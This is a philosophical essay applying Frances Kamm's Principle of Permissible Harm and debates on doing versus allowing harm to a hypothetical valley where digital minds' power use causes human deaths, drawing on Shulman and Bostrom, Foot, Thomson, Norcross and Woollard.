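# Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm and the Resource Use of Digital Minds

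## Digital minds, scarce resources and limits on harming people

The moral philosopher Frances Kamm devised the Principle of Permissible Harm to determine when someone may harm innocent people for the sake of a greater good. The answer depends on how the harm and the good are causally related. Roughly, the principle is more permissive when the good itself leads to the harm than when the harm comes from a mere means to the good. Kamm's cases are small and stylised, involving runaway trolleys and hospital patients.

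A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. Philosophers dispute whether such a mind could feel anything. This section assumes, for the sake of argument, that it could, and that it would matter morally as much as a human being. Digital minds would need electricity, land and materials, which people also need. Digital minds crowd people out when their use of these resources deprives people of them. People could die as a result. Could the digital minds' welfare make such deaths permissible, and does it matter how they come about?

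Shulman and Bostrom (2020), both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, give the fullest account of the resource side of the problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They argue that digital minds could come to have much stronger claims on resources than people have. They cite nothing by Kamm, so any conclusion about how her principle applies to digital minds is an inference from her work.

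### Why digital minds could have strong claims

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gains enormously more from any sacrifice than the rest of us lose by it. If the right act is always the one that produces the most welfare, everyone should be sacrificed to the monster. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could make this a practical problem. They find the name insulting and speak instead of a super-beneficiary, "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". They distinguish this from a super-patient, a being whose moral status is itself higher than a human's. The problem can arise without the more contentious idea of super-patients, if digital minds of ordinary moral status are cheap enough to run or numerous enough.

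The first consideration is how numerous digital minds could become, since software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it. In a fraction of a human lifetime, their population could grow as much as a human population would in several centuries, stopping only when some other resource ran out. Derek Parfit had already noticed that millions of lives are easy to picture, while a single life millions of times better than the best human life is not. Shulman and Bostrom also worry that if owners keep making minds until a mind's wage only just covers its running costs, wages will fall towards that level, which may be too low to keep a human alive.

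Digital minds would probably also need fewer resources than humans. They would not need human housing or transport, and weather and disease would not affect them. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. They offer this figure as an illustration, without measurements to support it, but if the true ratio were anything like it, there would be a powerful argument for favouring digital minds when energy is scarce.

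Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than people. A mind running a thousand times faster would experience a thousand years of life in one calendar year, and they take experienced time to be the right measure of what a longer life is worth. Doubling a mind's speed takes close to double the hardware, but speed lets a single existing mind keep turning extra resources into extra life long after a human in the same position would have run out of ways to benefit. The argument therefore has some force even for people who see no value in creating new minds.

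They describe six further paths, including more intense pleasures and preferences that take very few resources to satisfy. Some of these depend on a particular theory of well-being, but needing few resources to live and being easy to copy depend on hardly any theory. The valley example below therefore uses only those two.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that rejecting the view that only welfare counts does not remove the difficulty. Even if nobody commits a deontological violation, meaning a breach of a duty not to treat people in certain ways, such as robbing or attacking them, human interests may still suffer, because digital minds could have the stronger claim to state aid and natural resources. They give the example of a basic income that a state pays to every resident out of taxes. Once digital minds qualify and multiply, an equal share falls below what a human needs to survive. If the state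 instead divides the money to give equal benefits, it would buy a digital mind a year of life with money that could have bought a human a day.

To make their point, Shulman and Bostrom assume there is no violation. Whether that assumption holds in a given case depends on what duties people owe one another when a greater good is at stake.

### Side constraints

Act consequentialists hold that it is always right to do whatever brings about the greater good. The standard case against them is Transplant. In the version made famous by Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985), a surgeon has five dying patients, two of whom need a lung, two a kidney and one a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and he declines. May she kill him anyway and use his organs to save the five? Everyone Thomson asked said no.

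The numbers alone cannot settle the question, because people answer differently in another case with the same numbers. Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, described a runaway tram whose driver can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five workmen are on the first track and one is on the second, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. Foot thought we should say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one workman.

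Philosophers who reject consequentialism usually explain Transplant by appealing to a side constraint. In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) describes a side constraint as a factor that takes priority over producing the greater good, rather than one that is merely weighed heavily against it. If killing merely counted a hundred times as heavily as letting die, a surgeon could kill one patient to save a hundred and one. Under a side constraint, increasing the number of patients she would save never by itself makes the killing permissible.

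Nozick, who invented the utility monster, also gave the best-known defence of such constraints. He argued that society consists only of separate people, each with one life, so one person's gain cannot make good another's loss. On the interpretation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, the constraint forbids killing one innocent person even to stop somebody else from murdering three. Nozick left open whether a constraint might give way to avert "catastrophic moral horror". McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, report that some philosophers let constraints yield when nothing else will avoid a catastrophe. Traditional Catholic moral theology, by contrast, forbids ever intentionally killing an innocent person. The possible exception for catastrophes matters for digital minds because one site might hold so many of them.

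The tram case also raises a problem for the constraint. If there is a constraint against harming people to produce a greater good, why may the driver steer into the one man? Kamm takes this to be the real challenge of the trolley cases. Anyone who accepts the constraint has to explain exactly what it rules out, given that it does not rule out turning the tram.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

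The oldest answer is the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. It distinguishes harm that an agent intends, as an end or as a means, from harm that the agent only foresees. According to the doctrine, an agent may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even if it would be wrong to cause that harm as a means to the same good. The surgeon needs the young man's body, so his death is part of her plan, while the tram driver has no use for the death of the man on the track. Foot remarks that if the man survived by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver would not climb down and kill him with a crowbar.

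Under the doctrine of double effect, an agent may cause harm that they foresee but do not intend only if certain conditions are met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists the traditional conditions: the act must be good or at least indifferent in itself, the agent must not will the bad effect, the good effect must not come about through the bad one, and the good must be large enough to compensate for the bad. Modern defenders often add a duty to keep the harm as small as possible. The usual illustration compares a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, with a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target knowing that the same number of civilians will die. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the terror bomber but excuse the tactical bomber if the target is important enough to justify the deaths.

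Thomson considered testing whether a victim serves as a means by asking whether the agent could still save the others if the victim had gone out of existence just before the agent began. The surgeon could then save nobody, but someone who turns a trolley away from five people could still save all five. Thomson came to doubt this test because of a case in which the tracks loop round, so that the trolley would hit the five from behind if the body of one fat man on the side track did not stop it. The agent now needs the one man, yet Thomson could not believe that the extra track made turning the trolley wrong.

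It is also hard to say which harms someone intends. Foot describes explorers in a flooding cave whose only way out is blocked by a fat man, and who have a stick of dynamite. They could claim that they intended only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. Nobody would accept this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records no agreed account of how close a harm must be to what someone aims at before it counts as part of the aim. Warren Quinn, who wanted to save what is right in the doctrine, proposed asking instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something that furthers the agent's purpose. On Quinn's version the explorers' excuse is irrelevant, because they plainly meant to do something to the man.

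The more damaging objection is that the doctrine seems to permit too much. In another of Foot's cases, five hospital patients will live if the staff make a certain gas, but making it releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom they cannot move. His death would be only a side effect, yet making the gas still seems wrong. In a parallel case of Kamm's, a bomb would stop the trolley, but a flying piece of it would kill a bystander. Kamm also thinks the doctrine can forbid too much. She holds that a driver may turn the trolley even if his only motive is that his enemy is on the other track.

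Foot abandoned double effect and instead distinguished injuring people from failing to aid them. The surgeon may not kill one person to save five, because the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to aid. The tram driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few people as he can. Her distinction also covers a case much closer to a dispute over electricity. A doctor has enough of a scarce drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five others who each need a fifth. Foot thinks the doctor must give it to the five, since the choice is only between aiding one and aiding more. Elizabeth Anscombe, replying in the same issue of the *Oxford Review*, saw no reason why he must. She argued that if the drug goes to somebody who needs it, none of the others has been wronged, because it was not owed to any of them.

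Foot's distinction does not settle the trolley cases either. Thomson replaced the driver with a passer-by at a switch, who would merely let the five die if he did nothing. In 1985 she judged that he too may turn the trolley, but she retracted this in 2008. Kamm agrees with Thomson's earlier view, and she adds a case that counts against Foot even if Thomson's later view is right. Suppose the driver is about to kill the five and can stop the trolley only by pressing a button that topples a fat man off a bridge onto the track. He would then kill one instead of five, just as he does when he steers, but Kamm thinks he may not press the button. If she is right, whether he may kill the one depends partly on how that person comes to die. In her principle, Kamm tries to specify which ways are permissible.

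### A valley with too little power

In an invented example, with round figures that are not estimates, a valley has 105 megawatts of electrical power. A million digital minds there use 100 watts each, or 100 megawatts in total. Ten thousand people there need 1 kilowatt each, or 10 megawatts in total. If the minds run in full, the people get 5 megawatts, half of what they need. One person's supply would run ten minds, a ratio much more favorable to the people than the 120 to one in Shulman and Bostrom's illustration.

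The example has five versions. Ten people die in each, and only the manner of their dying changes.

- Shortage: the minds draw their 100 megawatts, and ten people die for lack of power.
- Expansion: the minds, once living, choose to take more land and power, and ten people die of the loss.
- Heat: waste heat from the machines that run the minds kills ten people.
- Exhaust: fumes from the generators that power the site kill ten people.
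- Scanning: engineers destructively scan ten unwilling people in order to make the minds.

In every version, the minds' good is assumed to be large enough to outweigh ten deaths, if a good of this kind can outweigh them at all. Because the good and the number of deaths stay the same, any difference in what is permissible must come from how the deaths are caused.

The example stipulates that the minds cannot be slowed down, although running them five per cent slower would be an obvious remedy for the shortfall and would free 5 megawatts if power use rises in proportion to speed. Thomson similarly stipulates that her trolley's brakes have failed and that her valley has steep sides. Kamm defends such artificial cases as something like scientific experiments. They hold everything else constant so that two principles give different answers, and giving the agent a better option would defeat that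 purpose.

Thomson's test separates Scanning from the other four versions. If the ten people were moved out of the valley beforehand, the minds could still live in Shortage, Expansion, Heat and Exhaust, but in Scanning the engineers would have nobody to scan. An engineer might plead that he wanted the scans and not the deaths, but that is the same excuse the explorers gave. Under double effect, then, the other four versions belong together, so a death from generator fumes is in the same class as a death from lack of electricity. Foot's hospital gas case is a good reason to distrust that grouping.

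## What the principle permits and forbids

Kamm's principle starts from Foot's hospital case, which Kamm calls the Gas Case. Hospital staff can use a gas to save five patients, but doing so would kill a sixth. Kamm agrees with Foot that the staff may not use the gas, even though the death would be only a side effect of saving the five.

Turning the trolley is also a means of saving five people that kills one person as a side effect, and his death helps nobody. Kamm therefore thinks a theory of permissible harm has to explain why someone may turn the trolley but may not use the gas. Most writers compare the trolley with Transplant, or with toppling a fat man off a bridge, where the difference could be explained by saying that the agent uses somebody. That explanation doesn't cover the gas case, because nobody uses the person whom the gas kills. Kamm (1989), in *Harming some to save others*,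 was already working from the comparison between the trolley and the gas, and she has kept to it since.

### Four relations between the harm and the good

In her 2013 lectures, Kamm sorts the cases by how the harm to the one person relates to the good of the five. In Transplant, the harm is a means to the good, since the surgeon cannot get the organs without killing the man.

In the Gas Case, the harm is a side effect of a mere means, which is something that causes the greater good but is no part of it. The gas causes the patients' recovery, but their recovery does not consist in there being gas in the room. Kamm's Bomb Case and Two-Trolleys Case have the same structure. In the Bomb Case, a bomb moves a trolley away from five people, and a piece of the bomb kills a bystander. In the Two-Trolleys Case, a trolley is heading for five people, and a passer-by can stop it only by turning a second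 trolley, which is running harmlessly on its own track, into the first. The second trolley will kill someone on the way. Kamm thinks the passer-by is not permitted to turn it.

Two-Trolleys also counts against an explanation Thomson offered when she changed her mind in 2008. She suggested that people wrongly approve of a bystander turning the trolley because this seems a much less drastic assault on the victim than pushing a man to his death. But the passer-by in Two-Trolleys also only turns a trolley, and Kamm doubts people would approve of that.

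The harm can also be a side effect of people already being safe. In the Lazy Susan cases, nobody can turn the trolley, but the five are sitting on a large swivel table that a bystander can turn to move them out of the trolley's way. In Lazy Susan I, their moving to safety pushes somebody else into the trolley. In Lazy Susan II, their weight in the safe place sets off a rockslide that kills somebody. Kamm thinks the bystander may turn the table in both cases.

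In the remaining case, the ordinary trolley case, the harm comes from a means that constitutes the good. Nothing else threatens the five, so their being safe consists in the trolley's moving away from them. Kamm calls their safety the "noncausal flip side" of the trolley's movement. That same trolley kills the one. In Two-Trolleys, by contrast, a second trolley kills the one, and it has to cause the first trolley to move. The verdict on Heat will depend on what makes a relation noncausal, which is open to dispute.

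Kamm uses Lazy Susan II to reject a simpler explanation of the trolley case, on which turning the trolley is permissible because the one person then faces exactly the threat the five faced, in the same way. The rocks in Lazy Susan II never threatened the five, yet turning the table seems permissible, apparently for the same reason as turning the trolley.

Five people's survival counts as a greater good because they will live for years, but the rocks fall within moments of their reaching safety. Comments from Derek Parfit led Kamm to specify that only the first instant of their safety causes the rockslide. That instant helps to cause the rest of their lives, but it is also part of those lives, so it is not a mere means to them. The agent must have good reason to expect the rest to follow, because nobody may turn a trolley onto one person to give five others a single extra instant of life.

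### The wording of the principle

In the lectures, Kamm condenses all this into a short statement that she calls rough. It concerns serious harm to innocent people who are not threatening anybody.

- An act is permissible if the lesser harm comes from the greater good, from a component of that good, or from a means that constitutes either of them. This holds even if the harm comes directly.
- An act is impermissible if a mere means to the greater good causes the lesser harm, at least if it does so directly.
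- An act is impermissible if a mere means causes a lesser harm that is itself a mere means to the greater good.

The principle permits the harm in Lazy Susan and the ordinary trolley case. The rule about harm from a mere means covers Gas, Bomb and Two-Trolleys, and the remaining rule covers Transplant and the man on the bridge. Kamm is more lenient about a mere means that does harm only by disturbing something already in the surroundings, and the word "directly" leaves room for such cases.

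Applying the principle means first identifying what does the harm, then asking how it is related to the good. Kamm (2016), in *The Trolley Problem and Aggression*, corrects the philosopher Guido Pincione for starting with the agent's act instead. Throwing the switch only causes the five to be safe, so the bystander would fail the test if it applied to that act. But the trolley is what does the harm, and its turning constitutes the five people's safety.

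Pincione had argued that if a bystander may turn the trolley, a government might be entitled to tax some citizens for the benefit of others. Kamm's reply applies the principle to competition for goods. She thinks the greater good occurs only when poor people have the money, not when the subsidy becomes law. If the subsidy law also requires the government to raise taxes on the rich, a mere means to the good causes their loss, as in the Bomb Case. Suppose instead that the government briefly funds the subsidy from donations or investment gains. The rich can then buy less because the poor are buying more. Here the good itself causes the loss, so the principle allows it. A contest over electricity is similar, except that the ten people in the valley lose their lives rather than purchasing power.

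### From the first version to Productive Purity

The version in *Morality, Mortality* (volume 2, 1996) was simpler. It permitted a lesser harm caused by the greater good itself or by a means that had the greater good as its noncausal flip side. It ruled out the bomb. Later versions keep both permissions and are meant to handle harder cases.

Kamm developed the most elaborate version, the Doctrine of Productive Purity, in a chapter of *Intricate Ethics* (2007) on nonconsequentialist constraints on harming. Brand-Ballard's review, also titled *Intricate Ethics*, describes the doctrine as absorbing and replacing the Principle of Permissible Harm, while Norcross's *Off Her Trolley?* (2008) treats it as one part of that principle. The two descriptions differ mostly in their labels, since Kamm returned to the older name in 2013.

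The doctrine is about what Kamm calls "evil*", which is either an evil to a person or the involvement of a person, without their consent, in something that will foreseeably lead to an evil to them. Seizing a man for his organs is therefore already an evil*, whether or not the surgeon aims at his death. For the same reason, the explorers with the dynamite cannot excuse themselves by saying that they did not aim at a death.

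The principle's first clause applies to an evil* that lacks a sufficient justification to begin with. A greater good cannot justify such an evil* if the evil* is needed to produce that good. When the surgeon kills the healthy man, no part of the five recoveries exists yet, and they will exist only because he dies. The clause makes an exception when components of the greater good cause the evil*. The good can then justify the evil*, even if the evil* goes on to help sustain the good. An extension of Kamm's subsidy example illustrates this. Suppose that the rich being able to buy less somehow enables the government to continue the payments, and that there would otherwise have been no point in starting them. The loss to the rich is now necessary for the lasting benefit, but Kamm still thinks the principle permits the loss because the poor people's first gains caused it.

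The other clause covers side effects as well as harms that the agent needs. An act is permissible only if it is possible for every such evil* to result from the greater good "working itself out", or from means noncausally related to that good. Kamm makes a possible exception for indirect side effects. The fumes in the Gas Case fail this test because they come from the gas and would kill the sixth person whatever happened to the five. Kamm includes the word "possible" so that the verdict does not rest only on how events happen to turn out. She asks whether the act requires a harm to succeed. An act that could have achieved its end without the harm may pass even if the harm is what actually achieves it.

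Woollard (2008), in *Intricate Ethics and Inviolability*, explains the doctrine as a modified downstream theory. On a plain downstream theory, a harm is permissible only if the good causes it. Kamm calls her own view merely "downstreamish". It also permits harms caused by a component of the good, or by a means that constitutes the good. And it permits some harms that come after a component of the good but help to secure the rest of it, as when one man's body stops the trolley on Thomson's looping track.

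The statement of the principle hardly changed when Kamm's lectures became a book, *The Trolley Problem Mysteries*, judging by the passage quoted in Metapsychology's review of it. Kamm had already conceded in the lectures that the wording is too strict in one respect, since it seems to forbid turning a trolley away from five people when a further harmless step is also needed to remove a second threat to them. The wording is also too permissive in another respect. Suppose a man is keeping five strangers alive, which he has no duty to do, and must turn a runaway trolley either into his own life-support equipment or into a bystander. Kamm thinks he should let it wreck the equipment. The survival of the five would be the greater good, but they have no right to his continued help and could not complain if it ended. So she thinks it matters whether anyone would have a complaint if the good did not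 come about.

Kamm goes further in her reply to the commentators in the book and in the 2016 article. One of the cases that first led her to the principle was a variant of Foot's in which a harmless gas cures the five, but their restored normal breathing stirs up germs that kill someone else. Kamm had taken this to be a case of the greater good causing the harm. She now points out that the germs were there independently and did the killing. In a purer case, which she calls Cramped Quarters, six people are packed so tightly that when five recover, their expanding chests stop the sixth from breathing. Kamm does not say whether a doctor who knows this may cure the five. If not, perhaps it is permissible for the good to cause harm only through something else in the surroundings.

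If a harmless gas merely shifts air that carries germs to a bystander, Kamm suspects that the doctor may use it, although the gas is a mere means. This would challenge the principle's central contrast between mere means and the good itself, because the two would be treated alike if an independent thing did the killing. She suggests calling such a rule the Independent Intermediary Principle, but does not adopt it. The verdict on the ordinary trolley case would stay the same, because the trolley was already there and its movement constitutes the saving. The change could matter a good deal for the valley, because harm from the minds' own lives and harm from the equipment that supports them could then fall under the same rule.

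### A permission, with limits

The principle permits some harms but does not require anyone to cause them. Kamm thinks a bystander may turn the trolley but has no duty to. A driver who would otherwise kill the five might have a duty to turn it. Likewise, if an official in the valley may let the minds run in full, it does not follow that he must.

Kamm thinks the person on the side track may resist being harmed by sending the trolley back, even though it will then kill the five. The five would be no worse off than if nobody had turned it, and whoever turned it infringed that person's right not to be harmed, even if with good justification. Applied to the valley, this suggests that an official might be permitted to supply the minds, and the people this would kill might be permitted to cut off the supply. But Kamm hesitates to extend this reasoning from trolleys to government. She doubts that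 citizens may resist a justified tax as the person on the track may resist the trolley.

The principle covers harming people, but it does not directly cover failing to aid them, and it does not cover every loss. Kamm thinks that if five people near a rich man will otherwise die, a bystander may take five dollars from his wallet against his wishes, although taking the money is a mere means to saving them. The rich man has a duty to help at so small a cost. If the sum were larger than his duty required, she thinks the limits on how the loss comes about might apply again. In other cases people have extra protection. A country under missile attack may not divert a missile onto a neutral country, even if this would kill twenty foreign civilians and save a hundred of its own.

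An act the principle normally forbids can become permissible when it replaces something worse. Suppose a bystander is about to turn the trolley onto one man, which is permissible, but finds he could instead topple the man in front of it, which would only paralyse the man's legs. Toppling him would be wrong if it were the only way to save the five. Here it spares him from death, so Kamm thinks the bystander may do it, and perhaps must do it if he is to save the five at all. She calls this the Principle of Secondary Permissibility.

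The principle as a whole applies only to agents who ought to be impartial. Kamm came to see it as having two separable parts. The first distinguishes ways of causing harm, and the second requires that the good be greater than the harm. Someone trying to save his own life is bound only by the first. He may not bomb the trolley if the bomb will kill five bystanders, but he may shield himself even if the trolley glances off the shield and kills five. In 2007, on Brand-Ballard's account, Kamm held that he may not push the trolley away from himself onto the five, but by 2016 she thought he may. So an official who allocates power between minds and people must satisfy both parts, while minds or people acting to preserve themselves may have more latitude.

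### How firm the judgments are

Kamm considers her own judgments about cases and revises the principle until it fits them. She thinks one person's careful reflection achieves more than a survey. She also accepts that a principle found this way still needs support from some plausible idea of what people are owed.

Norcross, a consequentialist, doubts that the judgments can support the principle. He has presented the cases to many hundreds of students. When he describes the trolley first and Transplant second, more than 95 per cent say that one may turn the trolley, and about 85 per cent then say that one may not take the organs. When he reverses the order, a larger majority condemns the transplant and a much smaller majority allows turning the trolley. He also tried a case of Peter Unger's in which the agent can stop a trolley by steering a large man on motorised roller skates into its path.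 When students heard this option together with two other ways of saving people, between 75 and 85 per cent said that it was at least permissible. When they heard it as the only alternative to doing nothing, between 65 and 75 per cent in all but one of his classes said that it was impermissible. Every student said that the two extra options should make no difference.

Although these classroom results are informal, they are awkward for anyone who treats such judgments as data. They weaken some parts of the principle more than others. Most students condemned the transplant whichever case came first. The case of the man on skates casts more doubt on a general ban on using people as means, and the finer contrasts have even less support. Norcross reports that he found nobody who shared some of the judgments Kamm's argument depends on. Woollard is far more sympathetic to the project, but she too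 suspects that many readers will have no clear intuitions about Kamm's finest distinctions. In the valley, then, a verdict that rests on the comparison with Transplant is more secure than one that needs a fine distinction between causing a good and constituting it.

### Why Scanning is forbidden

In Scanning, the scanning that kills the ten people also makes the digital minds possible. Both clauses of the Doctrine of Productive Purity rule it out. The good that is supposed to justify the scanning depends on it, and the deaths cannot result from any component of that good because the ten die before any digital mind has lived.

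The scans are a mere means to the good, not a component of it, because they kill people before any of the good exists. An engineer might object that the information in the ten brains becomes part of the minds. But the surgeon could say the same of the organs, which become part of the five patients, and taking the organs also kills before any of the good exists.

Under a side constraint, creating a million minds does not by itself make it permissible to kill ten people. Secondary permissibility does not justify the killing either, because destructive scanning kills the ten and so spares them no harm. The only remaining justification is the disputed exception for catastrophes, which would apply, if at all, when existing minds were about to perish, not when engineers merely wanted to create new ones.

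### The five versions, placed provisionally

Scanning is the only version the principle settles so far. Exhaust looks like the Gas Case, because the fumes come from a generator that merely supplies the minds with power. The classifications below are inferences from Kamm's principle, and all assume that the minds' good is large enough to outweigh ten deaths.

| Version | What leads to the ten deaths | Closest case | Provisional verdict | Question left open |
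|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage | The minds draw power that people need | Lazy Susan, if this is harming at all | None yet | Does using up a shared resource harm people, or only fail to aid them? |
| Expansion | Living minds choose to take more land and power | Lazy Susan | May be permissible | Is a loss that the minds choose to impose an effect of their good? |
| Heat | The machines that run the minds give off heat | Trolley or Two-Trolleys | Permissible if running the machines constitutes the minds' good, forbidden if it only causes it | Which of these does it do? |
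| Exhaust | Generators that power the site give off fumes | Gas | Forbidden | Would it matter if the harm came only indirectly, through something already in the valley? |
| Scanning | Engineers scan people to make the minds | Transplant | Forbidden | Could a large enough catastrophe override the constraint? |

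## When using up resources counts as harming people

Kamm's principle is about which ways of harming people are permissible, so we can't apply it to Shortage until we settle whether minds that use up the valley's power harm the ten people who die or only fail to leave them enough.

If using up resources is only a failure to aid, the ten have much weaker protection. Kamm thinks that a person with a spare life preserver may throw it to five drowning people instead of to one, although the one has no duty to agree to this. No side constraint forbids saving the greater number. An official distributing electricity could reason in the same way, and since one person's supply runs ten minds, the minds would usually get it. The classification also affects what the minds must give up. On Kamm's view, people who would otherwise kill should make great personal sacrifices to avoid it, while people who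 would otherwise let others die may have no duty to make them.

### Would the ten have lived without the minds?

Kamm distinguishes killing from letting die by asking what would have happened to the victim if the agent and any life-support devices he provides had not existed, with everything else held constant. If the victim would have lived, as a pedestrian would have without the driver who runs him over, he loses a life that he had independently of the agent's provision, and the agent kills him. If the victim would still have died, as a drowning man would have without the onlooker who throws no rope, he loses only the life he could have had with the agent's help, and the agent lets him die.

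Whether an agent harms people or lets them die does not depend on whether the agent moves. Kamm thinks that a man whose life-support equipment keeps five strangers alive would let them die by disconnecting it, because they would lose only what he was providing.

Norcross objects that this way of drawing the line assumes what it is meant to explain. In one sense, every murder victim needed his killer's help, since he needed the killer to refrain. Kamm has to say that refraining from killing someone does not count as helping him, but this already requires a distinction between doing and allowing. Norcross suspects that no such distinction is both metaphysically robust and clearly important to morality, though he does not develop this worry.

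His complaint applies directly to the valley. If the minds help people by leaving 5 megawatts unused, then the ten lose only what they would have had with the minds' help. But if leaving power alone is no more a form of help than refraining from murder, the minds kill them. The meaning of the word "help" is not enough by itself to decide which is true.

Norcross also cites a pair of cases by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, while Jones, who planned to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning and watches him die. Rachels thought the two men equally bad and concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives Kamm's reply that if killing one of the men would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Many readers may have no firm view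 about that, but Kamm has a better case, in which a trolley is heading for five people and a bystander could turn it onto five others. It seems clear that he must not turn it, though either choice would be permissible if killing and letting die were morally equivalent. Some distinction therefore appears to matter, but a trolley is not a shared resource, so the case doesn't show how to draw the distinction when people compete for one.

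### Taking away someone's protection

Electricity keeps people warm and medical equipment running. If people die when it fails, they die of cold or illness. Using up the power is therefore more like removing a barrier that protected someone from a trolley than like pushing him under it.

*If This Is My Body* (Woollard 2013) gives an account of doing and allowing harm that covers the removal of barriers. Suppose Bob has a snakebite and will die unless he reaches a hospital. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and a parked car will stop it if nobody moves the car. Bob drives the car to the hospital, and the boulder kills Victor. On Woollard's account, Bob merely allows the boulder to kill Victor if the car is Bob's, but does harm if it is Victor's, even though Bob's movements are the same in both cases.

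Woollard explains the difference by looking at the sequence of facts that leads to the death. The boulder's rolling downhill is part of that sequence. The absence of a wall in its path is normally just a background condition, and someone who contributes to the death only by bringing about that absence merely allows the harm. But if the missing wall belonged to the victim, its absence is part of the sequence, and the person who removed it has done harm.

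"Belonging" here is a moral notion that requires less than legal ownership. Something belongs to a person if it is his to use for now, so that his wishes about it count for more than other people's. A hired car belongs to the driver in this sense. Woollard extends the idea to things that neither the agent nor the victim owns. An unclaimed natural resource counts as the victim's if he is obviously using it, and a third party's resource counts as his if its provider intends it for him. Otherwise, she groups the resource with the agent's own.

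This also gives Woollard an answer to those who doubt that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters. My body would not really be mine if others were allowed to damage it, or if I had to put it at their service, whenever that was for the best. So for people's bodies to belong to them, there must be both a constraint against doing harm and some freedom to allow it. As Woollard says, the argument is conditional, and someone could reject it by denying that anything belongs to anyone. She thinks this is very implausible for bodies. Ownership is easier to deny for a river or a power station, and she agrees that people have weaker authority over external things than over their bodies.

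Other philosophers sort these cases differently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a firefighter puts a net under a man leaping from a burning building, and the man's enemy whisks it away. Most people would say that the enemy kills him, but Samuel Rickless thinks the enemy's malice distorts that judgment and that removing the net merely allows harm. Timothy Hall puts such cases in a third category, denials of resources, whose moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource. Hall's category fits a dispute over electricity well, but it doesn't settle who has a right to the electricity.

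### Power taken from homes

In the simplest case of a power shortage in the valley, the homes are already drawing the 10 megawatts they need when the minds divert half of it to their own machines. The ten people who die would have kept their supply if the minds had not existed, so on Kamm's test the minds kill them. Woollard's account gives the same result, because the people were using the power and their supplier intended it for them. It makes no difference that the agents are digital. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm thinks a machine can violate a person's moral status just as a human can.

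The verdict is less certain if the power company does the switching. Without the company, the homes would have had no electricity, so the company resembles the man with the life-support machine. On Kamm's test, it may be letting the ten die rather than killing them. In a similar case from Rickless, a doctor unplugs one patient from a respirator to save five new arrivals. According to the encyclopedia, this seems clearly to be a case of allowing harm.

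On Woollard's account, it would matter whose power the company is switching off. If households have paid for a month's supply, it is plausibly theirs for the month, as a hired car is the driver's, and cutting them off during that month does them harm. Once the contract ends, the company would merely allow harm by not renewing it. Woollard discusses a donor who has been feeding a village from his bank account for over a year. If he stops the payments, he only allows harm, although he may owe the villagers notice. A power company that doesn't renew a contract could likewise owe the households notice.

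Letting someone die can still be a serious wrong. Kamm observes that a bystander who has promised to save five people may do them an injustice if he fails to, and a utility with a legal duty to supply homes has in effect made such a promise. An official who orders homes disconnected cannot shift the responsibility to the engineers who carry out the order. In a note, Woollard points out that Elizabeth I killed Mary, Queen of Scots, even though someone else swung the axe, because the executioner acted on her order.

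The case for counting resource use as harm in Shortage is therefore strongest when the minds themselves divert the resources. Kamm's principle then applies, and what it permits will depend on whether running the hardware constitutes the minds' good or merely causes it.

### Power that people had hoped for

Suppose instead that the homes have never had more than 5 megawatts. A new station adds 100, people hope for a share of it, and all of it goes to the minds. Nobody disconnects anything, but the next winter ten people die who would have lived if they had been given a few kilowatts.

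Whether the ten would have lived without the minds depends on why the station exists. If investors built it only to run the minds, they would not have built it without them, and the ten would still have died. If people in the valley would have built it anyway and connected it to the homes, the ten would have lived.

Even that might not show that the minds killed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Shelly Kagan's case of a king's younger son who squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, now king, for food. The king refuses, and the younger brother starves. If the elder had never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and eaten well. Yet the king plainly lets him die rather than killing him.

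Kamm's proviso that everything else stays constant might deal with this. If the younger brother would not own the treasury even without the king, he starves either way. But that follows only if ownership of the treasury is held constant. In the valley, the corresponding question is whether to hold constant who gets the new station's output, which is what the minds and the people disagree about.

Philosophers call the starting point for such comparisons a baseline. If the baseline includes a share of the new power, the ten have suffered a loss; otherwise they have missed a gain. The choice of baseline can change people's judgments even when the facts are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that 200 people "will be saved" under a plan, 72 per cent preferred it to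 a gamble with the same average result. Only 22 per cent preferred the same plan when told that 400 "will die".

Critics have used this result to argue that intuitions about doing and allowing merely track how somebody describes the outcome. Kamm answers with the case of a driver who is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before a plague of snakes reaches town. He may not run over a healthy person blocking the road, even though the five also stand to lose lives they now have. She adds that the right baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, unless several causes would each have been enough. Camilla Colombo objects that this presupposes a particular account of doing and allowing. The new station case supports her objection, because "the minds do not intervene" could mean that they never exist, or that they exist and leave the power alone. The ten may die on the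 first reading and live on the second.

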